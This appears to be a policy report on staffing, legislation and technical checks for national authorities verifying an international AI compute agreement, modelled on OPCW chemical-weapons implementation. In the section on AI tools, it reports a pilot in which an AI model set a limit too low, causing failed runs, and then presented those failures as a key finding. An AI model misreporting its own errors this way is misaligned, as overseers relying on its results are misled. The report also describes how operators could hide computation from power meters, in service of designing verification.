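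Cooling equipment provides a second estimate that doesn't depend on the meter. Epoch AI estimates cooling capacity from the number and size of the fans. Where another figure was available for comparison, its model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. Chillers are hard to hide, but they show how much heat the site could remove, which may be far more than it currently produces.

Any electrical engineer who has worked on large buildings could do these checks, and the utility may be willing to lend one. The checks are best at catching large discrepancies, such as a company that declares 30,000 chips but runs 57,000.

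### What the chips have been computing

The best evidence of workloads available today is the data center operator's own records. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits in which cloud providers calculate how much computing each large customer used. The provider multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed used and the time in seconds, checks the result against the bills, and reports the totals twice a year. A customer could stay under a limit by dividing its work among several providers, so somebody has to combine their reports. A national authority could do this for all the providers in its country, but it would miss work the customer had moved abroad.

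These records show when and how much a customer computed, but not necessarily what they computed. If thousands of connected chips work for one customer for two months, that suggests a training run, and an investigator can ask the customer and the operator's staff about it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* rates whistleblower programs and interviews as relatively simple and well precedented, but says their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how well they lie. A small authority could set up a confidential phone line within weeks. For interviews, it would need an experienced interviewer and someone who has run an AI cluster and can recognize implausible answers.

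Technical methods that don't depend on anyone's honesty are still being researched. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects that both security features built into chips and monitoring devices attached to them could be circumvented until there is substantial further progress. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as labor-intensive but deployable now. It also cites a judgment that the most demanding audits, which include destructive tests of hardware and continuous monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible.

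Power readings illustrate how much research remains to be done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, find that even a perfect, tamper-proof meter limits hidden computing only weakly. The operator controls things that affect how much energy an operation uses, such as the number format and the chip's voltage. It can therefore run its declared work with less energy than the verifier assumes and use the rest for something else. In their measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, a schedule designed to cheat hid work equal to at least 41% of the machine's declared capacity. The margin shrinks greatly if the verifier can rerun the declared work and impose other restrictions, but that requires access to the customer's program.

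The same researchers are more optimistic about detecting whether training is happening at all. A large training run alternates between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so its power use rises and falls in a rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), they show that a meter taking at least two readings a second could detect this rhythm across a whole facility, and that hiding it would make training much more expensive. However, their power data are simulated, and other equipment with a similar rhythm would also be mistaken for training. Ordinary electricity meters take readings far too rarely, so the authority would have to install its own.

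Other work is at the laboratory stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the current flowing into an Nvidia H200. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all data that enters or leaves a cluster, but does not try to solve the problem of undeclared computers.

A small authority shouldn't hire people to develop any of this, because the inspectorate or a university can do it once for everybody. The authority can help now by requiring operators to keep their usage logs for several years, since nobody can analyze deleted logs later.

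### Secrets, escorts and discrepancies

Companies will resist all these checks if they think their secrets will leak. A data center's customer list is valuable to its competitors, and a trained model, which a thief could copy, is worth far more. The simplest protection is for the authority to collect as little as possible. It can ask for totals instead of raw logs, read sensitive records on the company's premises, and exempt small users. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* limits its proposals to uses of thousands of chips over several months, partly for this reason.

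The authority should avoid holding any AI models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that it may be easy to check whether a data center is secure enough to prevent chip theft, but harder to verify the much higher security needed to protect a model. A ministry with one information-security officer is unlikely to reach that level itself. Borrowing staff is also risky, because a contractor may have other clients in the industry and an expert on loan from another government may pass information back to it.

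Accompanying inspectors takes little work if visits are rare. The UK had five OPCW inspections in 2025, and all ended without unresolved issues. The host's officials meet the inspectors, settle disputes over what they may see and record what they were shown. Foreign experts can prepare these officials but can't replace them, because the officials exercise the state's legal powers of entry.

AI inspections might be much more frequent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, calls for continuous on-site verification of chip use. If this meant that human inspectors were present and escorted at all hours, each site would need about five escorts to cover a 168-hour week, allowing for leave and sickness, and ten sites would need about fifty. Cameras and sensors would need far fewer people, so host states have a strong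 interest in how the treaty defines "continuous".

Discrepancies between the register and the chips on site will be common, and most will be innocent. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 chips at a US supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a site with 57,000 chips would replace more than 250 a year, so a register that the operator updated annually would contain hundreds of wrong serial numbers even if nobody cheated. An official should first check for clerical errors, then ask the company to explain, and then visit. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists events that should lead to closer scrutiny, including missed reports, credible tips from third parties and computing patterns that don't fit the declared work.

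Outside experts can say whether an explanation is technically plausible, but a government will want its own official to decide whether to accept it. A false accusation could drive away investors or start a diplomatic row, and a missed violation could undermine the agreement.

### A minimum team

Existing organizations are only a rough guide to how many people a small AI verification authority needs. The OPCW accepts a national authority of one or two officials in a country with few chemicals to declare, but a country with little AI compute might not need an AI authority at all. The UK's annual report on its chemical weapons authority doesn't give staff numbers. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, but it mainly tests AI models and does research, which a host state could leave to others.

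The workload gives a better estimate of the staff needed. Suppose a country has ten large sites and visits each twice a year. If each visit takes three people two weeks, including preparation and the report, the visits take 120 person-weeks a year. An official works about 42 weeks a year after holidays and training, so the visits would occupy about three people full time. The authority also needs staff for its other tasks, whether or not anyone is traveling.

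| Role | People | Likely background |
|---|---|---|
| Head and contact for the inspectorate | 1 | Diplomacy or senior civil service |
| Lawyer | 1 | Regulation or export control |
| Registrar and data analyst | 2 | Tax, statistics or customs |
| Inspector | 2 | Customs, audit or police |
| Power and cooling engineer | 1 | Utility or data center |
| AI cluster specialist | 1 | Cloud company or university computing center |
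| Information-security officer | 1 | Bank, telecom company or military |
| Total | 9 | |

The figure of nine staff is a judgment. A state with two sites might manage with five by sharing the lawyer and security officer with another agency. With fewer than five, losing one person could stop the work. Even a team of nine has only one cluster specialist and one engineer, so it would need an arrangement to borrow replacements, perhaps from a neighboring state.

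### Recruitment and pay

The authority competes directly with the technology industry for only two or three of its nine posts. The cluster specialist gets offers from AI companies, and the engineer and security officer could probably earn more at the data centers they inspect. AI companies don't usually recruit customs officers or tax analysts.

Even in Britain, a rich country, the government pays technical AI staff much less than companies do. In 2025 the AI Security Institute advertised technical jobs at between about £65,000 and £145,000. These salaries included a special allowance on top of civil-service pay, which roughly doubled the pay of its more junior technical staff. AI companies in London were offering over £200,000 for comparable work, often with shares as well. A host state with lower civil-service salaries would start further behind, but it needs people who can run a cluster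 rather than invent a new model, and they cost less to hire.

Closing the pay gap would cost little compared with building the data centers. Paying three specialists $100,000 a year each above the normal scale would cost a government $300,000 a year. Epoch AI puts the typical capital cost of an AI data center at $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, so a 100 MW site costs about $3 billion, or ten thousand times as much. The bigger obstacle is likely to be civil-service rules that don't allow a 30-year-old engineer to earn more than the head of the ministry. Donors who want to help with recruitment should ask about those rules before they offer money.

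Governments can also hire people who care less about salary, such as data center engineers near retirement or young specialists who would value two years of seeing inside every large site in the country. The young specialists will leave, and many will join the companies they inspected. A waiting period before they can do so would reduce the conflict of interest but make the job harder to fill.

### Can AI tools replace the specialists?

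AI tools can already do much of an authority's paperwork. Avellar and Grunewald think language models could automate much of the review of export documents, which involves matching names, quantities and serial numbers across invoices and shipping records. False alarms do little harm because a person can check each one in minutes. Missing a real mismatch is worse, so the authority should have someone recheck a sample of the files the model has passed.

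The evidence on harder work is less encouraging. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI models on the kinds of task that Epoch AI's employees do and graded them by the same standards. The best two models met 65% of the criteria on average, and a human colleague would have had to correct every output. They did better on clearly defined work like data analysis than on work that required judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A verification authority must avoid this kind of mistake, because its analysts have to distinguish a faulty meter from a hidden training run, and the two can look the same.

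Newer models also fell short. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met Epoch AI's standard for employees. Models also misread technical graphs. The best model scored about 72% on a test of specialized professional charts in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, so an official should check a model's reading of a power trace against the trace itself.

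These limits may not last. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real freelance projects as well as a paid professional, as judged by humans (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026 (Import AI newsletter, 2026). An authority that makes a five-year staffing plan should expect to revise it well before the five years are up.

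For now, AI tools mostly replace staff whom a government can hire easily. They could do the work of one of the two registrars, but the cluster specialist would still have to check the model's analysis of the logs. The tools would make that specialist faster, and might let one person cover ten sites instead of five.

Using a company's own model to inspect that company creates a conflict of interest, however good the model is. If officials in Abu Dhabi used an OpenAI model to check what OpenAI was training at Stargate UAE, other parties to the agreement would have good reason to doubt the result, and the officials would be sending confidential records to the company they were inspecting. An authority could avoid both problems by running an openly available model on its own computers, if it has an engineer who can maintain them.

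## Drafting the law: model legislation and legal help

Even a fully staffed national authority needs a law that lets it demand a chip inventory. Nearly every state without a law to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention already has a draft, but some of those drafts have been stalled for years. An AI agreement would add a further difficulty because the numbers in its rules could go out of date within months.

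### The seven initial measures

In 2013 the Convention's members agreed on a new minimum for national laws, because they considered the earlier criteria obsolete and ineffective. OPCW calls its seven items the "initial measures":

1. definitions of terms such as "chemical weapon", "toxic chemical" and "precursor" (an ingredient of a toxic chemical)
2. controls on toxic chemicals, with reports on imports and exports of those on the Convention's lists
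3. a ban on the activities that the Convention forbids
4. penalties for breaking the law
5. application of the criminal law to the state's citizens abroad
6. a legal basis for more detailed regulations
7. a national authority

This is the minimum for a state with no chemical weapons and no declarable plant. A state with declarable plants must also be able to license any plant that makes the most dangerous chemicals, give inspectors access, protect confidential information and make companies supply the data for its declarations.

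By July 2025, 153 states had reported a complete ban on chemical weapons, but only 118 had reported full powers of access for inspectors. Part of the difference is harmless, because a state with no declarable plant doesn't need those powers. But an AI agreement would depend mostly on controls such as inspectors' access, so the number of states that had passed a ban would be a poor measure of whether the agreement was working.

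### Would two tiers work for AI?

An AI agreement could also have one tier of duties for every state and another for states with large data centers. The basic tier would need to include the ban, the penalties and the rule about conduct abroad, because citizens and companies of a country with few AI chips can still rent chips elsewhere. The OPCW's sample law applies the rule about conduct abroad only to individuals, but an AI version would have to cover companies too, since they carry out nearly all large training runs. The basic tier would also require a contact office and a rule that anyone planning a large data center must notify the state before building, but it could omit a chip register and inspectors.

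A state that starts drafting its law only when data center construction begins will probably move up a tier too late. DayOne's campus in Johor grew about ninefold in less than two years. By contrast, the Philippines joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but its president did not sign the Chemical Weapons Prohibition Act until April 2025, according to Manila Bulletin's *Marcos signs law enforcing chemical weapons ban* (2025).

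A state could instead pass both tiers at once, with the second taking effect only when a data center reaches a certain size. Similarly, the OPCW's sample law obliges the government to set up a system of declarations and licenses "should the circumstances require", so that when a plant appears, officials can act without going back to parliament. Some states have already adopted the additional measures without reporting any declarable plant.

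Malaysia, Indonesia, the UAE and Brazil, the four most likely candidates for help verifying AI activity, have all reported chemical weapons laws that cover the seven measures, as has Thailand. These governments can evidently pass a technical law when they want to. Nairobi and Lagos also have data center markets, but Kenya has reported no law and Nigeria's covers only some of the measures. Help with drafting may therefore matter more for the next group of host states than for the current one.

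### The 2003 plan of action

Sample laws for the Chemical Weapons Convention existed before it took effect in 1997. The Commonwealth's *The UN Convention on Chemical Weapons* (1994) contained one, with explanatory notes. But sample laws weren't enough to get most members to pass full legislation. Sims (2003), in *The Importance of National Implementing Legislation for the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reported that only 42 states, or 28% of the members, had laws covering all the key areas. Of 86 states that answered an OPCW questionnaire, 11 had no legislation to enforce even the Convention's basic prohibitions.

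In October 2003 the members adopted a plan of action on Article VII. *Achieving Effective Action on Universality and National Implementation* (Spence 2005) describes its four parts: identifying what states needed, finding resources to help them, setting a timetable, and having the OPCW's governing bodies check progress. Every member was supposed to have its law in place by November 2005. The Secretariat also set up a network of legal experts and published a drafting kit in 2003.

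The plan started slowly. Few states responded formally, and few offered to help others. The number of states with comprehensive laws rose from 52 in February 2004 to 53 in June.

More than twenty years after the deadline was set, 62 states still lack complete laws. The criteria changed in 2013, so earlier figures are hard to compare with later ones, but under the current criteria the number of states with complete laws rose from 107 in 2013 to 131 by early 2026 (OPCW 2026). At that rate, about two a year, the remaining states would take roughly another thirty years. Progress would probably have been slower without the plan, but a deadline and free legal advice weren't enough to make every parliament act.

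### How a state gets help with its draft

A government can start by checking what its existing laws cover. The OPCW provides a questionnaire that lists the required definitions and controls, and officials mark each as present, absent, partial or in progress. The OPCW's *National Implementation* page also offers suggested wording with commentary and a collection of laws that other members have passed.

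The fullest sample text is the OPCW's *National Legislation Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014). Its 28 articles cover the initial measures, with blanks for prison terms, fines and the level of intent a prosecutor must prove. The definitions need little work because they come almost directly from the Convention.

The state can then send its draft to the Secretariat, whose lawyers comment on each provision. In the year to February 2026 they reviewed drafts from Namibia, the Netherlands, Sierra Leone, Trinidad and Tobago, and Uzbekistan. The Netherlands is rich and hosts the OPCW's headquarters, so asking for a review needn't be an admission of weakness. Proud governments might be more willing to accept legal help from an AI inspectorate if it offered every state the same review.

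Written comments don't always resolve the problems in a draft law, so the Secretariat also holds national legislative review forums. Namibia's was in Windhoek on April 30, 2025. Namibian delegates received the comments beforehand, then discussed the gaps and inconsistencies with the Secretariat in person. Sao Tome and Principe had a similar forum. Both ended with an agreement to revise the draft and stay in touch, but neither state had a complete law by July 2025.

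For a bill that is nearly ready, the OPCW has the Influential Visitors Programme, which brings politicians and senior officials to The Hague. The Marshall Islands sent a delegation with three members of parliament in July 2025. They spent three days discussing the bill and the obstacles to its approval, and presented a plan for getting it passed. OPCW dates the law's adoption to September, but the certificate on the Nitijela of the Marshall Islands' *Prohibition on Chemical Weapons Act 2025* gives October 3. (The Nitijela is the country's parliament.)

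The Marshall Islands passed its law within three months of the visit, but it might have done so anyway, because the programme selects states in the final stages of adoption. Between July 2025 and early 2026, the number of states with complete laws rose by one and the number with no reported law fell by one, presumably both because of the Marshall Islands.

States can also get help from VERTIC, a non-profit organization in London that helps governments draft their laws, remotely or by visiting the capital. VERTIC's *Legislative assistance to implement the CWC* describes this help as free and coordinated with the OPCW. A government can amend its existing laws, pass a law on chemical weapons alone, or pass an omnibus law covering several treaties on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

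The IAEA gives similar help with nuclear law. Its lawyers comment on drafts and train officials, and it publishes a handbook with model provisions. It encourages states to deal with safety, security, safeguards and liability for accidents together, so that one regulator doesn't have to work from several conflicting statutes.

An AI inspectorate could copy most of this cheaply, since a few good lawyers could serve many countries. A non-profit like VERTIC could also start before a treaty exists by helping host states with registration and reporting rules they might want anyway, but it couldn't draft the ban until governments agreed on what to prohibit.

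### Why drafts stall

Of the 27 states with no reported law in July 2025, all but Eritrea and Papua New Guinea had told the OPCW that they had a draft in progress. "In progress" may overstate the status of some drafts. Equatorial Guinea's entry dates from 2007 and Haiti's from 2016, while the Gambia, Niger and Somalia had abandoned their drafts and planned to start again.

The OPCW gives several reasons for the delays. Some governments have more pressing business. In some countries an election brings in new ministers, and the Secretariat has to start over persuading them. Elsewhere the ministries disagree, don't coordinate or don't know how the adoption process works. Staff turnover and poor records hold up the bill in several countries. Only "a few" countries report that they lack the expertise to write a draft.

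Model laws therefore solve one of the less common problems, though a small justice ministry may badly need them. Richard Guthrie notes in CBW Events' *National implementation at WG6* (2025) that competition for parliamentary time delays biological weapons laws too.

Chemical weapons bills mostly stall because nobody cares enough to push them. An AI bill might get more attention, because data centers bring in a lot of money, but it would also have more opponents. If it forced data centers to name their customers, well-funded companies would have a reason to lobby against it. Legal advisers would need to work with economists and engineers to help ministers answer those companies.

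Adding verification clauses to a bill already on the agenda would avoid part of the wait. Malaysia's AI Governance Bill, for example, could include a chapter on data centers if the Digital Ministry and the trade ministry agreed. If they can't, a narrow amendment to an existing statute may be quicker, though its wording may not quite cover the new problem, as with Malaysia's 2025 permit rule.

### Keeping the law up to date

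The Chemical Weapons Convention has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, that governments must control and report on. In November 2019 its members agreed to add Novichok nerve agents and some other chemicals to Schedule 1, which covers the most dangerous substances. The change took effect for all members on June 7, 2020. The *NGO Statement on National Implementation of the CWC* (2021) points out that countries which had copied the old list into their laws had to amend those laws.

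Five years later, 82 of the 193 members had implemented the change, including some whose laws needed no amendment. Another 12 were working on it, and the remaining 99 hadn't done it or hadn't told the OPCW. Of those 99, 27 had no reported law to update, but the other 72 had at least a partial law.

The OPCW's lawyers found four ways in which national laws bring in the schedules, and each puts the job of updating on somebody different:

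| Where the list is | What has to happen when the treaty changes |
|---|---|
| In the act itself | Usually parliament amends the act, unless it lets a minister do so |
| In regulations | A minister or agency issues new regulations |
| In a national control list | The office that keeps the list amends it |
| In the Convention's own annex, to which the law refers | Nothing, if the courts accept that the reference includes later changes |

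The legislature of the Marshall Islands chose to refer to the Convention's annex for the list of scheduled chemicals. Botswana's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition)* act is less clear because it gives the Convention, "including any amendments thereto", the force of law, but defines a scheduled chemical as one on the act's own list. If the two lists differ, a defendant could argue that the shorter one applies, and criminal courts often resolve such doubts in the defendant's favor.

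Automatic updating has drawbacks too. It lets an international body change what counts as a crime at home, which some constitutions don't allow. A court may also read the reference as meaning the annex as it stood when parliament passed the law. The OPCW's kit suggests a compromise: parliament keeps the list in the act but lets the government amend it by regulation. This avoids another vote, but somebody in a ministry still has to notice when the annex changes and get the list updated.

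A slow update would do more damage to an AI agreement. Suppose the agreement bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and the computing power needed for a given capability halves every year (an illustrative rate). After five years, developers could get the same capability from about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. If the agreement had lowered its limit to match but a host state still applied the original one, the state would allow runs 32 times too large. Even a two-year delay would leave the state's limit four times too high.

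The Convention bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, whether or not the chemical is on a list. Sims stresses that national laws must go equally far. Otherwise, a chemical missing from the lists would escape the criminal law as well as reporting. This safeguard would be hard to copy for AI, because the developer of a large training run may have an entirely peaceful purpose, and the size of the run may be the only thing that makes it illegal. If the law sets the size threshold wrongly, there may be no other ground for prosecution.

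An AI law could refer to the inspectorate's most recently announced limit and make it binding at home after, say, 60 days, without ministerial action. To keep control, parliament could set a floor below which the limit couldn't fall without a new vote. This would reassure ordinary businesses that a foreign committee couldn't suddenly make their computing illegal. The floor would also go out of date, but parliament would have years to revise it.

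The law should define AI chips by their performance, since a list of product names would not cover the next generation. It also needs a rule for training runs that are under way when the limit changes. One option is to let the developer continue under the old limit for a fixed period, provided it reports the run at once.

### A sketch of an AI law

The table sketches an AI law for a state with large data centers. The numbers are placeholders, and the ban assumes an agreement that limits the size of training runs.

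| Clause | What it would require | What the host state would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Define chips by performance, data centers by power and chip numbers, and large training runs by the agreement's current limit. Count neighboring buildings under common control as one site. | How the terms fit its company and property law |
| Ban | Nobody may carry out, or knowingly host, a training run above the limit. The ban covers government bodies, and citizens and companies abroad. | The level of intent a prosecutor must prove |
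| National authority | A named office has a budget and the power to demand records. | Which ministry it belongs to |
| Registration | Owners register sites above 5 MW before building and list the chips before switching them on. Existing sites have 90 days. | Forms and fees |
| Reporting | Operators report each large customer's computing every six months and keep usage logs for five years. Resellers must identify their own customers. | Reporting dates, and how to treat foreign resellers |
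| Entry | Operators of registered sites consent to inspection as a condition of registration. Other sites require consent or a warrant. | The notice period and which court issues warrants |
| Confidentiality | Officials may share company data only with the inspectorate, for enforcement or in an emergency. | How this fits with its freedom-of-information law |
| Penalties | Late reports lead to daily fines. False records and illegal training runs can lead to prison and an order to switch off the chips. | The amounts and maximum sentences |
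| Updating | New limits take effect 60 days after the inspectorate announces them, down to a floor in the act. | The level of the floor |

The reporting clause has to cover resellers like Speedmatrix as well as landlords like YTL. The government can enforce it against a reseller that has staff or property in the host state. A reseller with neither could ignore the clause, so the law might forbid data centers from renting chips to foreign resellers that refuse to report.

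Governments may resist a ban that covers their own computing, but there is good precedent for including it. After vigorous debate, Britain added a section to its Chemical Weapons Act 1996 that applies the act to public servants in the same way as everyone else. Australia and Canada had already bound their governments. Sims, who argued for the British clause, wanted to stop anyone using government service as an excuse. Military AI would be harder to include, and a national law could go no further than the agreement's parties would accept.

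Delayed entry is a bigger problem at a data center than at a chemical plant. Under the Marshall Islands' law, officials first ask the person in charge for consent, then apply to a court for a warrant if that person refuses. A chemical plant's operator can't easily remove all the equipment in that time, but a data center's operator can stop a training run and delete its logs in minutes. If operators consent to entry when they register, officials avoid this delay. For unregistered sites, the law could let officials order the operator to preserve records while they apply for the warrant, and make deleting those records a separate crime.

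Copying the Marshall Islands' penalties would be a mistake. A company or person that breaks the reporting rules there faces a fine of up to $25,000 or up to 25 years in prison. The maximum sentence is the same as for using a chemical weapon, and a judge is unlikely to impose a sentence close to that for filing a report late. The fine would not deter the owner of a $3 billion data center. Daily fines based on the company's revenue would be more credible.

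### Do imported laws fit?

Local lawyers may object that a text from The Hague won't work in their courts, and the Secretariat partly agrees. The Secretariat warns in its kit that the provisions are illustrations and "not meant as model provisions for inclusion in national drafts". Some states put their chemical weapons offenses into a general penal code, where a long list of treaty definitions may not fit. States also choose different kinds of national authority. The Philippines picked its Anti-Terrorism Council, and the Marshall Islands picked its environmental protection agency.

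The Marshall Islands, a small state, kept its law close to the kit's sample text. Its definition of a chemical weapon is almost identical, which does no harm and makes it easier to cooperate with other countries. The drafters also made sensible changes. Under the sample text, officers can seize chemical weapons without a warrant, but the Marshall Islands allows this only in urgent cases. The drafters used an existing power in the country's environmental law for entry to buildings.

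Other parts of the act fit together badly. Section 116 allows international inspectors into any facility "described in Section 116", but that section doesn't describe any. Another clause gives the Convention "as set out in the Schedule" the force of law, although the act's table of contents lists no schedule. A judge could probably work out what parliament meant, but a company could still use these flaws to dispute an inspection, and a few weeks' delay could be long enough to finish an AI training run.

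The objection is therefore fairly strong for entry, penalties and court procedure, but weak for definitions and reporting. If Malaysia and Indonesia counted chips differently, nobody could add up a customer's computing across Johor and Batam. A model AI law should require common definitions and units, and include alternative versions of the procedural clauses for different legal systems. The Marshall Islands' delegation discussed its bill with the Secretariat less than three months before the vote, but the mistakes were still in the final text. Advisers should check a bill again after the last amendment, while parliament can still correct it.

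## OPCW training for national authorities and the Programme for Africa

Once a state has a law, its officials have to learn how to use it. The OPCW trains them through courses, written guides and exchange visits. Since 2008 it has also run a programme for Africa, where fewer than half of OPCW members have a complete law. Hundreds of Africans attend the programme's events each year, but very few of them study verification. The number of African states with complete laws has probably not risen since 2023.

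### How the OPCW trains officials

An online course on declarations and inspections comes closest to training in verification. OPCW's *The Programme to Strengthen Cooperation with Africa on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) describes the April 2025 session, in which officials could refresh their knowledge and compare experiences over about two weeks. Four Africans took part, from Burundi, the Gambia, Kenya and Morocco. The Gambia and Kenya had no reported law implementing the Convention, so their participants probably had no legal means of making a company supply the figures they had learned to declare.

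Customs training reaches more people, because chemicals cross borders even in countries that make none. Officers learn to spot and prevent illegal shipments of chemicals listed in the Convention, and laboratory staff learn to identify suspicious samples. In May 2025 the OPCW brought 28 participants from ten African states to its technology center in the Netherlands for three days of talks, tabletop exercises and laboratory demonstrations. It also trains the people who teach at customs academies. At a workshop in Luanda in December 2024, participants from Portuguese-speaking countries discussed how to add the Convention to their national courses. If they do, new recruits will learn about the Convention in their own countries, and the teaching can continue after any one official leaves.

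A National Implementation Framework is a written, step-by-step guide for national authorities on how to carry out the Convention. In the year to May 2025, the Secretariat was helping Kenya, Mauritania, Togo, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe develop theirs. Such a guide is probably most useful to a new official who has no notes from their predecessor.

The OPCW also pairs experienced national authorities with ones that need support, and the two visit each other. In the latest round, the OPCW reported visits between India and Kenya, Malaysia and Sri Lanka, and the United States and Guatemala. The mentors share what they know about running a national authority, passing the necessary legislation, receiving inspectors and controlling trade in listed chemicals. They can also answer questions that a general course may not cover, such as how to get figures from a customs department that is reluctant to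 share them.

Expertise in verifying chemicals does not by itself enable a state to verify AI activity. Malaysia's officials know enough about chemical verification to mentor another government, but Malaysia has no register of who uses the AI chips in Johor.

Any effect of mentoring on legislation is hard to see. OPCW's *The Programme to Strengthen Cooperation with Africa on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023) describes three earlier mentoring pairs: Britain with Zambia, Brazil with Mozambique, and Morocco with Mauritania. Of the six states mentored in the two rounds, only Sri Lanka and Zambia had complete laws by July 2025, and Zambia apparently had its law before the British visited. Six states are a small sample, and two years is a short time to pass a law. Counting laws would also miss any improvement in how a national authority runs.

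### History of the Programme for Africa

The OPCW's Director-General created the Programme for Africa in 2007 to guide the Secretariat's work with African members. It was supposed to last from 2008 to 2010, but five three-year extensions carried it to the end of 2025. A seventh phase runs from 2026 to 2028 and will bring the total to 21 years. Officials change jobs and their successors need training, so the extensions don't necessarily mean the programme failed. But a donor who plans to help a state with AI verification for only three years should probably expect to stay longer.

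The programme has grown more active over time. In its fifth phase, from 2020 to 2022, the Secretariat ran 154 activities for about 2,500 participants despite the pandemic. Africa's share of participation in OPCW training rose from 15.8% in 2019 to nearly 27%, which matches its share of the membership (52 of 193 states). The programme held 55 activities in 2023 and, by OPCW's count, 67 in 2024.

The Secretariat designed the sixth phase (2023 to 2025) after surveying African members about their needs. *The Sixth Phase of the Programme to Strengthen Cooperation with Africa* (OPCW, 2023) commits the programme to focusing on results rather than simply holding events. Each participant gets a basic plan for what to do after the course, and should report back to the national authority and pass on what they learned. The national authority should keep a database of everyone the OPCW has trained, which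 would be an easy way to find a replacement when an official resigns.

Preparations for the seventh phase began in March 2025 with another survey, and the Secretariat intended to submit the finished plan to the OPCW's Executive Council a year later. OPCW's *Call for Nominations for the Twenty-Fourth Regional Meeting of National Authorities* (2026) lists the phase's priorities and progress on the agenda for a June 2026 meeting in Monrovia, along with declarations, inspections, mentoring, and whether customs officers had carried out their plans after training. The last item is a good sign because it requires someone to check what the officers did after returning home.

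The events scheduled for 2026 otherwise look much like those of earlier years. OPCW's *Invitation to Apply for an Analytical Skills Development Course* (2026) offered two weeks of laboratory training in Pretoria in June, and OPCW (2026) announced a September course and exercise there on responding to chemical emergencies.

### A year of activity

Between June 2024 and May 2025 the Secretariat organized 58 activities in which about 850 Africans from 46 states took part. The OPCW designed 26 of the activities for Africa alone, and the others were mostly courses and meetings for all its members. The table sorts the activities by the seven objectives of the sixth phase.

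| Objective | Activities | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out the Convention at home | 7 | Conference on passing laws, Windhoek |
| Control toxic chemicals crossing borders | 4 | Workshop for customs academies, Luanda |
| Respond to chemical accidents and attacks | 22 | Course for hospitals, Nairobi |
| Improve chemical safety and security | 8 | Laboratory safety workshop, Milan |
| Strengthen laboratories; share knowledge of peaceful chemistry; build visibility and partnerships | About 17 in total | Course in chemical analysis, Pretoria |

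The figure of 17 is what remains of the 58, assuming that the OPCW's list and its total count activities in the same way.

Only one of the 58 activities was a course on declarations and inspections, and its four African participants were about 0.5% of the year's total. These figures somewhat understate the programme's contribution to verification, because customs officers supply trade data for declarations and officials discuss declarations at their regional meetings. Laboratory training can also help, and in 2024 an Algerian laboratory qualified to analyze environmental samples for the OPCW.

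The emphasis on emergencies was deliberate, though. The plan for 2023 to 2025 was to train 300 emergency responders from 35 African states, but to bring only ten states to the course on declarations and inspections.

The emergency training is well designed. One series taught police from French-speaking countries to investigate chemical incidents. In October 2024, 18 people from eight states took an online foundation course, and the next month the group trained for a week in Côte d'Ivoire. Another online course followed in early 2025. In April, the remaining 14 people, from seven states, took an advanced course where they practiced documenting a scene and taking samples. Meeting the same people four times lets instructors build on earlier lessons and see who has dropped out.

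It also complicates the statistics. If the OPCW counts attendance at each course separately, these 18 people account for 64 of the 850 participants.

The best evidence that the training lasts comes from a 2023 exercise in Algiers. OPCW (2024) reports that 81 emergency responders from 33 African states took part, and that the instructors were East Africans whom the OPCW had been training since 2016, partly at a center in Uganda. Preparing these former students to teach people from other regions took seven years and steady support from foreign partners.

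### What happened to the laws

In the sixth phase, the OPCW wanted 28 African states to have complete laws by the end of 2025, up from 23 in January 2023. Togo reported its law in February 2023 and Djibouti adopted one later that year, bringing the total to 25. The total was still 25 in July 2025, when another 11 states had partial laws and 16 had reported none. By March 2026 the OPCW had recorded only one more complete law worldwide, presumably the Marshall Islands', so Africa almost certainly missed the target by three.

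The number of African states with no reported law fell from 19 to 16 between January 2023 and July 2025. Keeping the law current is a bigger problem, since 38 of the 52 states either hadn't adopted the 2019 additions to the Convention's list of chemicals or hadn't told the OPCW whether they had.

It is harder to judge how much the programme has achieved since 2008, because the criteria changed in 2013 and a fair comparison with African laws in 2007 is no longer possible.

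Poor attendance doesn't explain the missing laws. Of the 16 African states with no reported law, 14 sent somebody to at least one activity in the year to May 2025, almost the same proportion as among the states with complete laws (22 of 25). Attendance was clearly not enough to get laws passed, but the training may still have helped. The OPCW aims some events specifically at states without laws, and there is no way to know how those states would have done without help.

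The Windhoek conference of April 2025 came closer to addressing the real obstacle, which is persuading politicians to pass a law. Its 53 delegates, from 23 states, studied how bills get through parliament and used role-play to practice arguing for a law. An official who can answer a skeptical minister may help a bill more than one who has memorized the lists of chemicals, but the people who have to be convinced usually do not attend such conferences.

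### Kenya

Kenya has belonged to the Convention since it took effect in April 1997 and is one of the programme's most active participants. Kenyans attended 21 of the 41 activities listed under the first four objectives in the year to May 2025. Two of those took place in Nairobi, one on how chemical sellers should check their customers and one on preparing hospitals for a chemical attack. Kenya sat on the programme's steering committee in 2023 and received laboratory equipment from Germany. With British funding, Kenya's government chemists have been working towards the qualification that the Algerian laboratory achieved.

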